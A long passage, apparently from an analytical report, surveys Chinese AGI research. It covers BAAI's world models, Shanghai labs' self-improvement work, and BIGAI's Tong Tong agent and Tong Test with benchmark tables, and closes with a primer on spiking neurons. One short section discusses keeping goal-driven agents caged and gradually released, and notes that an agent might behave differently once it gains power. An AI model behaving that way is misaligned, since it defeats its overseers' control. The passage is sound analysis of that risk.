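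The institute's 13 listed members work in four areas: large models, computer vision and robotics, brain-computer interfaces, and applications of AI in other disciplines. Their subjects include self-driving cars, medical images, drug discovery and AI for the courts. The institute has a joint laboratory for brain diseases with Ruijin Hospital and the games company miHoYo, and another with a self-driving company. Most of these projects could belong to a computer science department that does not pursue AGI. They might still contribute to AGI, since a system with broad abilities would need vision, language and reasoning, but the university does not explain how it will combine them into one system.

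A university can adopt a name of this kind more easily than a city government can set up a new institution, because a school of computer science can regroup professors it already employs. The name may also help the school attract students and grants. Local governments use the term freely too. In December 2023, according to Jamestown, Inner Mongolia held a general AI competition with more than 120 companies and launched a centre for combining general AI with industry. Being on step 1 is a weaker sign of commitment for a unit of this sort than for BIGAI, whose founders created an entire institute around the goal.

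### BAAI: from the next word to the next state

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is a different institution from BIGAI, though both are in Beijing and have similar names. It is older and became known for the large models that Zhu criticises. It was founded in 2018 to build a "world-class academic and technological innovation ecosystem", according to *Turing Award winners speak at Beijing AI conference* (2026), a report on the state news portal China.org.cn. That description of its aim does not mention general AI.

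BAAI became known abroad in June 2021 for Wu Dao 2.0, a model that worked with both text and images. It had 1.75 trillion parameters, the numbers a neural network learns in training, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. This comparison somewhat favors Wu Dao because its design, called a mixture of experts, passes each input through only part of the network. It therefore used less computation for each answer than its parameter count suggests.

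BAAI has since moved towards world models. Qian reports in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that BAAI forecast these would emerge in 2026 as the main pathway to AGI. BAAI argued that the industry was moving from predicting the next word to predicting the next state of the world, and that AI was beginning to grasp causality and continuity in space and time.

A language model takes the text so far and estimates how likely each possible next token is, a token being a word or part of a word:

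P(next token | tokens so far)

In training, the model's estimate is compared with the token that really came next, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make that token more likely. A world model that takes account of actions has a different task:

P(next state | current state, action)

The state might be the position and speed of every object in a room, or a compressed version of what a camera sees. Suppose a robot's hand is next to a full cup. A language model can finish the sentence "if you push the cup too hard, it will…" because it was trained on many similar sentences. A world model should predict where the cup and the water will be half a second after a push of a particular strength. The robot can then use the model to simulate several pushes, compare the results and pick one before it moves. Qian draws the same distinction between reasoning models, which search through steps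 expressed in language, and world models, which plan by simulating physical consequences.

This kind of planning has two well-known difficulties. Each prediction starts from the previously predicted state, so small errors grow as the robot looks further ahead. Also, most video, the cheapest source of data about the physical world, shows what changed but not the forces that caused the change. A model can learn from it that cups near the edge of a table often fall without learning how hard a push it takes.

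BAAI has also broken less completely with language models than its slogan implies. In 2024 it released Emu3, which converts images and video into tokens and learns to predict the next token, the same method used to train language models on text. If this approach works, BAAI's world models will extend the large-model route to AGI and have little in common with Zhu's alternative.

In June 2025 BAAI released the WuJie family of models. According to China.org.cn, it includes a "native" multimodal world model, a general model for brain science and a model that acts as a brain for robots. A "native" multimodal model learns from several kinds of data together from the start, whereas many earlier systems attached an image component to a finished language model. BAAI also simulates brains, which is part of the brain-inspired line of research.

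According to Qian, BAAI's director, Wang Zhongyuan, has said that embodied AI's ability to interact with people in the real world is key to AGI. This statement and the forecast about world models put BAAI on step 3. Its leaders and its occasional publications name AGI, but the aim it stated when it was founded did not.

More than 200 experts and 40 company founders and executives attended BAAI's eighth annual conference on June 12 and 13, 2026. Its 25 seminars covered topics such as AI agents, world models, embodied AI and "AI self-evolution". Andrew Barto, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward), said by video that this method would be central to truly autonomous AI systems that improve themselves. Whitfield Diffie, another Turing Award winner, predicted that machines would be doing everything by 2050 or sooner.

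China.org.cn's account of the conference does not use the terms AGI or general AI. This is weak evidence about the discussions themselves, because a short news report in English can easily leave out what speakers said. Some of the subject matter was certainly close to AGI, since a system that could improve itself and do everything people do would meet most definitions of it.

### Generalists and experts at Shanghai AI Laboratory

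In 2024, Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposed a different approach called "the fusion of generalist and expert" (通专融合). A large general model can discuss almost any subject but may be unreliable on hard chemistry problems. A specialised system, such as one that predicts protein shapes, can outperform human experts but is useless outside its field. Zhou wants a single system that has an expert's depth in at least one field and keeps its general abilities.

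One way to attempt this is to train a general model further on specialist problems, but it may then get worse at other things, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Another is to leave the general model unchanged and let it call specialist programs. This is easier, though the model must be able to detect when it needs those programs and when their answers are bad. In either case, success in one field is only a step towards AGI. Researchers who built an excellent chemistry system would still have to show that their method worked for law, engineering and subjects in which correct answers are harder to check.

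Under Zhou's proposal, each new area of expertise can become a useful product, so the laboratory's sponsors can benefit without waiting for AGI. This also makes the laboratory's motive harder to determine, because one that wanted only good industrial models might do much the same research as one trying to reach AGI.

Qian sees Zhou's influence in China's 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030), which calls for parallel progress on general-purpose and industry-specific models. Qian thinks this exactly mirrors the fusion that Zhou had described two years earlier. The ideas are similar, but developing two kinds of model side by side is different from fusing their abilities in one system. The planners also had a closer source in the industry ministry, which called for coordinated development of general large models and industry-specific ones in June 2025, according to the Jamestown Foundation. Zhou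 may have influenced the ministry, or both may have been responding to the same market, where companies were already adapting general models to particular industries.

### Agreement on the physical world

Zhou and Zhang Bo both put interaction with the physical world at the final stage of AGI development. Zhang, who directs Tsinghua University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence and began working on embodied AI in the 1980s, describes a progression from language models interacting with people, to AI agents acting in virtual worlds, to robots acting in the physical world. Zhang thinks most AI research has wrongly treated thinking as separate from the body and its surroundings. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, also considers embodied AI crucial, but expects large models to remain the foundation for everything that follows.

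Qian argues that coordinated messaging cannot fully explain why so many company founders, academics and scientists close to the state have arrived at a similar design. In this design, a model perceives the world, predicts the effects of actions, acts through a robot and learns from the result. There are scientific reasons to take the idea seriously, since the physical world supplies richer and more surprising data than any simulation, and people are the only existing example of general intelligence.

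There are also less scientific reasons to favor embodied AI, as Qian acknowledges. American export controls limit China's access to advanced chips, while its factories are very good at making robots. If AGI depends on robots, the chip shortage matters less and China's manufacturing strength matters more. Officials may support embodied AI mainly because the workforce is shrinking, and they can work for years with scientists who believe in embodiment without having to agree with them about AGI.

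Qian also mentions academicians of the Chinese Academy of Sciences who have explicitly named AGI as their goal. "Academician" is an honour for individual scientists, many of whom, like Zhang Bo, work outside the academy, so their statements do not commit the academy's own institutes. The best known of these institutes in AI is the Institute of Automation (CASIA), whose research on spiking networks belongs to the brain-inspired route.

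### The Shanghai Innovation Institute's closed loop

In September 2025 the Shanghai Innovation Institute (上海创智学院), a state-backed laboratory that also trains graduate students, published research on what it called agentic cognitive intelligence. The research described a "self-evolving closed loop" (自进化闭环). Qian considers this an attempt at recursive self-improvement, where AI systems help build better AI systems. Leading American companies treat recursive self-improvement as a likely route to AGI.

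The loop begins when an AI agent uses tools, for example to search for information or run a program. The software around the model, known as a scaffold, automatically records each step and what happens next. These records become training data for a new version of the model, which should use tools better and produce better records for the next cycle.

A loop like this lets a model learn from more than what people have already written, but the model can also learn its own bad habits. The loop therefore needs some way of separating successful attempts from failures. That is fairly easy when the agent writes a program, which either passes its tests or doesn't, but much harder when it writes a business plan. Progress in coding therefore doesn't guarantee progress in work where success is a matter of judgement.

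The institute also reported that the system had discovered more than 100 new neural network architectures, or ways of arranging and connecting a network's parts, in two days without human direction. Better architectures could improve the next generation of models, so this work is closer to recursive self-improvement than collecting training data is. The number alone is hard to interpret, because a hundred small variations on a known design may be worth less than one new idea, and an architecture that works well in a small experiment can perform poorly in a model thousands of times larger.

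The institute presented this research in terms of agency (能动性) and the adoption targets of AI+, the central government's programme for spreading AI through the economy. It did not talk about recursive self-improvement. Qian observes that state-backed laboratories interpret AI+ creatively to justify research aimed at AGI, but does not think they are deliberately hiding their ambitions. Automating programming and research is useful to a laboratory whatever it thinks about AGI. On this evidence, the institute belongs on step 4, because an outside analyst, not the institute, connects the work with AGI.

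The same caution applies to private companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has called AGI the company's goal, whereas many Chinese AI researchers regard MiniMax as purely commercial. Yet MiniMax reported in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. Counting mentions of AGI may therefore exaggerate the difference between the two companies' daily work.

### Laboratories with national missions

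Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen works on computing, networks and AI. Its director, Gao Wen, published an article in February 2025 on moving from weak AI to strong AI. In Chinese policy writing, "strong AI" can mean general AI. A 2023 *People's Daily* article that Chan translates equated the two terms and described strong AI as able to generalise from one case to others, as people do, and solve new problems creatively. If Gao meant the same thing, the laboratory belongs on step 3.

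Peng Cheng recruits for a much wider range of work. In February 2025 it advertised 129 positions in fields including robotics, data mining, software engineering and information security, according to *Brain-Computer Interface Systems, Qiyuan Lab, and the PRC’s AI Push*, a study in the Jamestown Foundation's journal China Brief. It offered leading scholars willing to return to China 3 million yuan in research funding and a 1 million yuan relocation bonus. These sums can't be counted as spending on general AI, since security specialists and AI theorists could apply under the same scheme.

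Qiyuan Lab in Beijing has much closer ties to the military than any body in the table. Its head, Liao Xiangke, is a major general in the People's Liberation Army, and its stated mission includes "reflecting the national will" and "serving the national strategy". It employs between 1,000 and 2,000 people, according to its recruitment page. Liao said in November 2024 that large language models were the laboratory's main focus, and it has been hiring specialists in brain-computer interfaces since 2023. The laboratory describes its field as "intelligent technology", according to China Brief, a term broad enough to include AGI and almost any other work in computing.

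## The Beijing institute's research programme: small data and big tasks

### The crow and the parrot

In the *Science* feature that BIGAI reproduced on its website, Zhu compares large language models to a parrot, which can mimic many words, and AGI to a crow, which can achieve its own goals in the real world. A crow that wants food it can't reach has to work out a new solution from a few clues. The feature is close to promotion, since its Chinese text ends with a note that BIGAI and Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence supported it.

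BIGAI calls the crow's way of learning "small data, big tasks". In the opposite approach, "big data for small tasks", engineers collect a huge number of labelled examples and train a system for one job, such as recognising faces. Zhu helped develop that approach in the 1990s. He has argued for "small data, big tasks" since 2010, according to *Framework, Prototype, Definition and Benchmark*, the abstract of his 2025 talk at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

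The slogan works better as a criticism of image classifiers, its original target, than of large language models, its current one. An image classifier uses big data for a small task. A large language model also needs enormous amounts of data, but it can translate, write programs and answer questions about law, so it is closer to big data for big tasks. Zhu needs a further argument to show that such a model cannot become general, and he looks for it in the knowledge that people use without noticing.

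### Five hidden quantities in one kitchen

*Dark, Beyond Deep* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2020) is the fullest scientific statement of the idea. It predates BIGAI and was written in the United States, at the University of California, Los Angeles, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Yixin Zhu is the first of its twelve authors, and Song-Chun Zhu is the last.

"Dark, Beyond Deep" argues that computer vision has mostly tried to establish what is in a picture and where, while much of what people understand from a picture is not in the pixels. The paper calls this missing part the "dark matter" of vision, after the invisible matter that physicists infer from its effects, and divides it into function, physics, intent, causality and utility.

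The main example is a kitchen with a person, a kettle, a ketchup bottle standing on its cap and a dog that seems to hang in mid-air. The function of a kettle is to hold and pour liquid, so this one probably contains water even though none is visible. Physics rules out a floating dog, so something must be holding it up, and a second look reveals a glass table. Causality links the tilt of the kettle to the water about to come out. Somebody turned the ketchup bottle over with the intent of letting gravity bring the sauce to the opening. Utility covers what people prefer and what they will give up for it. Whoever turned the bottle over presumably cares more about getting ketchup quickly than about keeping the bottle steady.

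Some things are "darker" than others, meaning that less of what identifies them is visible. A face is easy to recognise from its appearance. Chairs are harder because they come in many shapes and share little except that people sit on them. The water in a closed kettle is not visible in the image at all and can only be inferred using common sense.

This knowledge should reduce the need for data because it carries over between tasks. Someone who understands pouring can use an unfamiliar teapot or watering can without practising on thousands of them. The paper gives the example of a person making a cup of coffee in under a minute, using a single visual system to find the cup, guide the hand and locate the milk. An engineer using the usual method might train a separate model for each step.

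*Dark, Beyond Deep* reviews models that each handle a part of this common sense, and calls on other researchers to combine them in one representation. Combining them is the hard part, and BIGAI took it on when it opened later that year.

### Abilities, values and the structure that joins them

Zhu's design for a complete agent has three parts, and he treats any AGI system as a point in the space they define:

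agent = (C, U, V)

C is the cognitive architecture, which organises information and makes decisions. U is a set of functions for the agent's abilities, such as seeing, speaking, moving and learning. V is a set of functions for its values, which determine what it wants.

*The Tong Test* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a hungry monkey to show how a value leads to an action. Because it is hungry, the monkey gives itself the task of getting some bananas. Its knowledge of causes rules out jumping two metres into the air, which gravity and its muscles won't allow, so it climbs the tree. In Zhu's notation, hunger belongs to V and climbing to U, while C connects them.

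Reinforcement learning also uses the word "value", in a narrower sense. There it usually means

V^π(s) = the total reward an agent can expect from state s if it follows policy π

where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. A chess program's values are about winning chess and have no meaning away from the board. Peng and colleagues want an agent to have standing preferences, for tidiness over mess or cooperation over competition, that do not depend on the task it is doing. With such preferences it could find jobs for itself. A messy table would be a reason to start cleaning.

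They also define a task mathematically:

T = (φ_initial, φ_target), where φ = {s | f_i(s) = t_i, i = 1, …, k}

Here s is a complete state of the world, each f_i measures one feature of it, t_i is the required value of that feature, and k is the number of features that matter. The task of filling a cup needs only one feature, the amount of water in the cup. φ_initial contains every possible state in which the amount is zero, and φ_target every state in which the cup is full. Both sets include states with walls of any colour, so an agent can face the same task in many different kitchens.

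Features may also be social. Peng and colleagues represent a social state as an agent's beliefs about the physical world, expressed as probabilities. If a grandfather thinks his glasses are in the bedroom when they are in the kitchen, an agent could bring him the glasses, which changes the physical state, or tell him where they are, which changes only his belief.

The formula makes the idea precise, but the functions f_i are difficult to define for the tasks that make a household agent useful. It is easy to measure the amount of water in a cup in a simulator, but much harder to calculate whether a room is tidy or a guest feels welcome.

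BIGAI's operating system for such agents, TongOS, is meant to coordinate perception, planning and communication. BIGAI says the programming language TongPL should be able to describe tasks, actions, values, logic and uncertainty, and to express any computation that other languages can.

Zhu considers architecture more important than the amount of training. In the July 2026 interview with 晓静, he argued that animal species have different cognitive architectures and that no amount of data would take an animal beyond the limits of its architecture. He applies the same reasoning to language models. The analogy shows that such limits can exist, but only experiments can establish where they lie for a particular neural network.

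### Tong Tong grows up

Tong Tong, a simulated girl, is BIGAI's prototype of the design. Zhu calls her the first AGI agent. He described her upbringing in a March 2026 interview on the state broadcaster CGTN, which Geopolitechs transcribed.

Her first world was one small room, which Zhu compared to a cradle, with toys on a desktop. She learned to pick them up, move them and pile them into shapes. The researchers then gave her a whole room, where she could walk, dance and turn somersaults. Next they gave her an apartment with three bedrooms and a washing machine, and a family: parents, grandparents and later a younger brother called Tian Tian. About a year and a half before the interview, the team sent her to a kindergarten. By March 2026 she could explore an "AI Town", where one of her tasks was to find out who was responsible for a cat, apparently a stray that had scratched a woman. She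 had to go back and forth between different people to do it.

Deciding who is responsible for the cat is much harder than piling up toy blocks, where anyone can see whether the child has succeeded. The agent has to know whom to ask, judge whether they are telling the truth and understand what responsibility means.

BIGAI presented version 3.0 of Tong Tong at a Beijing technology forum on March 29, 2026. *全球首个通用智能人“通通”3.0版亮相* (何, 2026) reports that she can look for books and videos and learn from them on her own initiative, keeps a consistent personality in conversation, and has the mental level of a child of five or six. A BIGAI engineer said that Tong Tong's reasoning is visible from start to finish, and that this fundamentally avoids the invented facts and contradictions of large models. Visible reasoning makes errors easier to find but can't guarantee that there are none, because an agent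 can reason clearly from a false belief.

In the abstract of his 2025 talk, Zhu put her at the level of a three- or four-year-old, so by BIGAI's reckoning she gained about two years in roughly one. 晓静 describes the newer claim more cautiously, writing that by the team's own measure some of her abilities have reached the level of a five- or six-year-old. The limit to some abilities matters because a single age hides gaps between them, and a program may count better than any six-year-old but still be unable to tie a shoe.

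BIGAI's papers describe the world Tong Tong lives in and the proposed tests, but the evidence for her abilities comes mainly from launches, interviews and the talk. A demonstration can show that she solved a problem once, but not how often she fails or whether she can cope with an unfamiliar house.

### How the Tong Test works

BIGAI designed the Tong Test to measure this kind of progress. The name comes from 通, the character in BIGAI's logo. Peng, Song-Chun Zhu and colleagues reject the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in written conversation, because it covers only language and depends heavily on the judge. They also reject fixed lists of tasks, arguing that if 100 tasks are too few to prove generality, there is no reason to think 101 would be enough.

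Their alternative is a simulator that must generate new scenes for every test so that an agent can't memorise the answers. It describes each scene as a structure of objects and their relations in space, time and cause, then varies conditions such as whether a cup is full or a person is upset. People can enter some scenes through virtual-reality headsets, which makes events harder to predict.

The test has six scales, each with five levels. Five scales measure abilities: vision, language, cognition and reasoning, motor skills, and learning. Their levels are based on the milestones of infant development, the judgement of AI experts and the history of the field. The sixth scale measures values, and runs from physical needs and survival through emotional and social values to concern for the group.

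In one sample task, a cup stands dangerously close to the edge of a table. The agent gets no instructions and has to discover the task for itself. If it moves the cup to a safer place, the testers count this as a sign that it values safety. In the notation above, the cup is too near the edge in the initial states and no longer too near it in the target states.

A task usually draws on several scales. Peng and colleagues suggest that cleaning a table might need level 2 in vision, level 3 in motor skills, level 3 in cognition and level 2 in values. An agent's score on each scale is the highest level of task it can complete, so its result is a list of six numbers. The cognitive architecture gets no score, although Zhu regards it as decisive.

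The cup example shows how hard it is to test for values. A programmer could write a rule telling the agent to move any object that is within five centimetres of an edge, and the agent would pass without caring about anything. Testing it in new scenes would catch some such tricks. A better check would be to put the value in conflict with another, for instance by having the cup's owner ask the agent to leave the cup where it is.

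The argument about 100 and 101 tasks also applies to the Tong Test, because its designers accept that they can run only a finite number of tasks. They can reasonably reply that a random sample from a very large set of tasks is more informative than a fixed list. The result then depends on how BIGAI draws the sample, and a sample made up mostly of household scenes would be weak evidence of an agent's ability in mathematics or law. The platform may also supply any ability a model lacks, such as control of a body, so a low score could partly reflect the performance of the supplied component.

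Peng and colleagues propose the test but report no scores. The only clearly claimed result is the age of three or four in the abstract of Zhu's talk, which ICLR published without the six numbers. BIGAI therefore wrote the definition of AGI, built a test from it and announced its own agent's result. Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term AGI, finds such standard environments useful. But he told Mindplex, in *The Tong test for AGI*, that researchers should treat them as tools to play with and not as definitive measuring devices, because general intelligence is not a precise quantity like temperature.

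### Large models in BIGAI's simulated homes

BIGAI's more recent papers contain the numbers that the Tong Test paper lacks, mostly for AI systems built by others. *TongSIM* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator with 115 indoor scenes and a connected outdoor town. Its authors, again including Zhu, have released the simulator's code. They list their affiliation as the State Key Laboratory of General Artificial Intelligence at BIGAI and state that their ultimate objective is AGI.

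*Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models with Daily Composite Tasks in Home Environments* (2025) sets out eight everyday tasks that the institute used in one of its tests. Young children learn to do all of them. Two involve understanding objects (counting them and choosing gifts), three involve space (building with blocks, doing jigsaw puzzles and working out what buttons do), and three involve social life (setting a table, tidying a room and packing luggage).

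Sun and colleagues gave the tasks to 17 multimodal large language models from companies such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and ByteDance. At each step, a model received pictures of the scene and a list of objects with their names, colours and positions. It wrote out its reasoning, then chose commands such as "pick up" or "move to object", which the simulator carried out. The researchers did not retrain the models.

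| Model | Choosing gifts | Building with blocks | Jigsaw puzzle | Setting a table | Average of all eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.06 | 10.00 | 5.05 | 26.68 | 24.53 |
| o3 | 65.92 | 10.00 | 6.40 | 14.31 | 22.88 |
| GPT-5 | 69.06 | 3.75 | 6.03 | 28.68 | 21.54 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 65.44 | 8.75 | 6.03 | 19.81 | 20.51 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.30 | 3.75 | 6.58 | 15.75 | 14.48 |

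The best average score was 24.53 out of 100. Since the models received a list of what was in the room, errors in visual recognition can't explain all of the failures. The very low scores for blocks and puzzles suggest trouble with spatial planning, which supports Zhu's view that fluent language can hide a weak grasp of the physical world. The models may also have handled the simulator's commands badly, which a little training would have improved. The results do not include Tong Tong or human children on these tasks, so they can't show that Zhu's architecture does better.

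Another test in the paper measures social intelligence through a seating plan. The agent must seat a group of guests, played by large language models, in a room. Each guest has hobbies, preferences and people to avoid. The agent questions the guests, then explores the room, then proposes and revises a plan. The researchers built 7,000 problems from five room settings and 59 characters.

Gemini 2.5 Pro came first again, with an average of 47.8 out of 100. It scored 85.7 for avoiding conflicts and 56.2 for social preferences, but only 40.6 for preferences about the physical setting. The researchers also calculated how well a model put strong wishes ahead of weak ones:

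PG = S_high − S_low

where S_high is the share of strong preferences it satisfied and S_low the share of weak ones. Every model had a positive gap, and GPT-5's was the largest at 15.4 points. Zhu said in the July 2026 interview that all current large models hand in a blank paper on social intelligence. His own institute's results contradict this. The models did better on the social parts of the seating problem than on the physical ones.

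BIGAI used reinforcement learning to train its own agent for a simpler task, finding and clearing paper balls scattered through several rooms. The agent relied on a map of the area around it, about two metres square. It succeeded in 60% of trials, while people succeeded in all of them. The agent got stuck among furniture. It also had difficulty moving between rooms, which is not surprising with such a small map.

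These experiments also clarify what BIGAI means by small data. An agent may need few examples prepared by people but still need a great deal of simulated practice. To train agents faster, TongSIM can run many copies of a room at once, and the paper shows 48 side by side.

### A heart for machines

Zhu's 2025 book is called *为机器立心*, roughly "giving machines a heart". The character 心 means both heart and mind. Zhu told 晓静 that the phrase means giving an agent goals of its own, the ability to judge what is right and a way of understanding other people. In the book he calls large models "brains in a vat", which can talk but whose words have no real connection to the world. In July 2026 he told the state broadcaster's finance channel that general AI is in essence "making a person" and therefore needs people trained in the humanities.

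He traces the idea to the "Teachings of the Heart", a school of Chinese philosophy that holds, in his summary, that the reality we see comes from how our minds perceive. Peng and colleagues give practical reasons for it. They imagine a household machine that finds a baby crying on the floor. If nobody has trained it for that situation, it may do nothing. A small child might ask it for sharp scissors, and a machine that simply obeys would hand them over. No list of rules can cover every such case, so they want the machine to have values from which it can work out a response.

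They suggest two ways to instil values in a machine. Designers can write some values in directly, for example by giving human safety a very high weight, and the machine can learn others from people's reactions. BIGAI reports that a team led by Zhu has built a framework that lets robots infer a person's values in real time while they work together on a task and exchange messages, so the robot does not need a full list of the person's priorities before it starts.

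An agent with goals of its own is also more dangerous than a tool, because its goals may conflict with people's. Peng and colleagues want systems outside the agent to limit what it may do. In 2023, the AI researcher Stuart Russell asked Zhu how people could keep such agents in check. Zhu proposed starting them in something like a cage and gradually loosening the limits on their abilities and values, as regulators do when they allow self-driving cars on certain roads. He added that people could control agents better if they could read the agents' cognitive architecture directly.

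This last point is the main safety advantage Zhu claims over large models, whose inner workings are hard to interpret. But Peng and colleagues allow an agent's values to be explicit, implicit or both. If an agent learns its values implicitly, its designers may find them as hard to read as those of a language model. Gradual release also has a weakness, since an agent that behaves well in a small world may behave differently when it has more power.

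### Large models by December 2026

Zhu says that giving large models more data, parameters and computing power will not be enough to produce AGI. He also said in his July 2026 speech that a language model is essentially a tool for matching statistical patterns, without real understanding, reasoning or knowledge of causes. The first claim may be right even if the second is wrong.

The second has become very hard to defend. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem in theoretical computer science. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, considers the proof's construction completely new. A parrot could not have produced a construction that nobody had described before.

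Large models have also advanced in areas where Zhu still saw serious obstacles in July, such as long-term planning. The evaluation group METR found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. Models have also made some progress in deciding what to do next. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn let Claude Opus 5.5 choose the experiments in eight open-ended research tasks, and it used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 human experts.

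Other evidence is more favourable to Zhu. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its staff on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts. All of these results come from work done on a computer, so they are weak evidence of whether a model could look after a kitchen. BIGAI's household scores do address that question, but only for models from 2025 or earlier.

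In the July interview, Zhu had already argued that a gain in one ability should not be taken as a sign that AGI is near, because AGI would also have to set its own goals and act on its own values. He added that without a stable understanding of the world and of cause and effect, a system that scored well on particular problems would not reliably do well in open environments.

This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a mathematical proof settles the matter, but it shifts the question slightly, from whether a machine can do the work to whether it has values of its own. Most people who worry about AGI, or hope for it, care about the first question, and Zhu's own definition in the *People's Daily* in October used that standard. By that standard, large models had come much further by December 2026 than Tong Tong had in anything BIGAI had published.

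Zhu's narrower claim about scale remains open. The companies no longer rely on model size alone. They also use reinforcement learning, tools and teams of agents. If one of their systems reaches AGI, Zhu could credit these additions, while his critics could credit the large model.

In practice, BIGAI supports work on large models as well as its small-data approach. *TongSIM* opens by crediting large language models with having revolutionised the understanding of AI, and the simulator supports designs in which such a model plans while simpler software controls the body. BIGAI has also invested in 通芯智能, a chip company that Zhu initiated. According to 王 (2026), in *朱松纯联手海光四代架构负责人创业，通芯智能获数亿元融资，主打原生AGI芯片架构*, the company plans a single "native AGI" design that will run large models in data centres as well as world models and robots. Supporting large models makes commercial sense for a chip company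 because they are the largest market, whatever Zhu thinks of them.

### A model of the mind

In Chinese usage, brain-inspired AI can mean imitating the brain's cells, its circuits or the mental abilities it supports. BIGAI's programme is mainly of the third kind. The institute names cognitive science and developmental psychology as sources of its approach, and Tong Tong's education follows the stages of childhood. The (C, U, V) scheme does not require artificial neurons to behave like real ones, so an engineer could implement all of it in ordinary software.

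Zhu and colleagues use neuroscience mostly as evidence about what the mind does. They cite an experiment by Fang and He, who showed people pictures of tools and faces while a moving pattern kept the viewers from consciously seeing either. A part of the visual system associated with action still responded to the tools, but not to the faces. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that the brain processes what an object is for separately from what it looks like, which is why they count function among the hidden quantities.

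They also describe one model that more closely resembles actual brain cells. Grid cells, which help humans, mice and bats keep track of where they are, fire in a hexagonal pattern as an animal moves. In the model, a long list of numbers represents the animal's position and a matrix represents each movement, so multiplying the two gives the new position. After training, the model reproduces the hexagonal pattern and can plan a path.

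## Research modelled on the brain

BIGAI tries to reproduce mental abilities without requiring its software to work like brain tissue. Other Chinese laboratories start from the brain's biology and copy how neurons signal, simulate a small animal's nervous system, or build chips on principles taken from the brain. They all call their work brain-inspired, but success in one approach would not guarantee success in the others.

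Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2020) distinguish "weak" from "strong" brain-inspired AI in *China AI-Brain Research*. In the weak kind, researchers pick a mental skill, such as intuitive reasoning, and use any algorithm that produces it. In the strong kind, they write equations for what neurons do and run them on a computer. "Strong" here does not mean human-level, although some scientists believe that strong brain-inspired AI must come before AGI.

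### Brain science in the national plans

The Chinese government prioritised brain science about ten years before it prioritised AI. In February 2006 the State Council's science plan for 2006 to 2020 included "brain science and cognition" among its eight leading topics for basic research. In July 2016 its science plan for the 13th Five-Year Plan period ranked "brain science and brain-inspired research" fourth among the major projects. Hannas and colleagues point out that AI was not on that list.

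The Chinese Academy of Sciences began its own programme in 2012, with 600 million yuan over ten years to map how regions of the brain work together. It added brain-inspired AI in 2015. The neuroscientist Christof Koch told Hannas and colleagues in July 2020 that the programme had so far "netted only modest new scientific insights".

The national programme, known as the China Brain Project, took much longer to start. The government approved it in March 2016 as a 15-year effort. Yet when Beijing set up a brain research centre in 2018, the project had been discussed for five years but not formally announced, according to Scientific American's *Beijing Launches Pioneering Brain Science Center*. Scientists disagreed over how to choose projects and divide the money. Lu's *China Brain Project* dates the launch to September 2021, and the first funds arrived that December.

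Normile (2022), in *China's big brain project is finally gathering steam*, put the project's budget at $746 million, or about 5 billion yuan. According to the text of the article in the University of Tsukuba's *Journal Club (September 21, 2022)* (2022), eleven designated centres and about 50 research groups were to share the money. The first phase had 59 projects and about 3.2 billion yuan.

Officials describe the project's structure as "one body, two wings". The body is basic research on how the brain produces thought. One wing is the diagnosis and treatment of brain disease, and the other is brain-inspired computing, including brain-computer interfaces. Much of the budget therefore goes to neuroscience and medicine, so the total can't be counted as spending on general AI.

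Some of the scientists who shaped the project had general AI in mind. In 2016 the neuroscientist Mu-ming Poo and five colleagues, including Xu Bo of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation (CASIA), wrote of "the grand challenge of making a general AI". They meant a system that could handle many tasks, learn and adapt.

The programme is still running. In March 2026 the National Natural Science Foundation of China invited proposals for projects that must finish by December 2030, according to NYU Shanghai's *National Science & Technology Major Program on "Brain Science and Brain-Inspired Research"* (2026). The Ministry of Science and Technology has a separate major project for brain-inspired chips and their software, for which NYU Shanghai (2025) announced a call in December 2025. The outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan goes further than earlier plans and aims to "build brain-inspired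 artificial general intelligence systems", in the English wording given by New Vision (2026), a Ugandan newspaper.

### How a spiking neuron works

In an ordinary neural network, each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes on a number. It does this at every step, even if the number is close to zero. A neuron in the brain is silent most of the time. It gathers electrical charge from other neurons and sends a short pulse, called a spike, only when the charge reaches a threshold.

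Spiking neural networks imitate this behaviour. A common version of the model is

v(t+1) = λ·v(t) − V_th·s(t) + x(t+1)

s(t) = 1 if v(t) ≥ V_th, otherwise 0

where v is the neuron's charge, x is the new input, V_th is the threshold, and s records whether the neuron fires. The factor λ is the share of the charge that remains after some has leaked away.

Suppose the threshold is 1, λ is 0.8 and the neuron receives an input of 0.5 at every step. Its charge is 0.5 after the first step and 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.9 after the second. After the third it is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.22, so the neuron fires. The reset then subtracts the threshold, so the charge at the fourth step is 0.8 × 1.22 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.476. With this input, the neuron fires at every third step. A stronger input would make it fire more often.

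The main attraction of spiking neural networks is lower energy use. The human brain runs on about 25 watts. A spike has the value 1, so the receiving neuron only has to add a weight, which takes less energy than multiplying. If no spike arrives, a suitable chip can stay idle.

Even so, the model of a neuron is crude. It omits the chemicals that act across whole regions of the brain and the rhythms in which large groups of neurons fire together. An expert quoted by Hannas and colleagues estimates that a real neuron gets only 5% to 10% of its input from the previous layer of cells, and most of the rest from its neighbours and from cells further along. An artificial neuron usually gets almost all of its input from the previous layer.

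### BrainCog and SpikingBrain at CASIA

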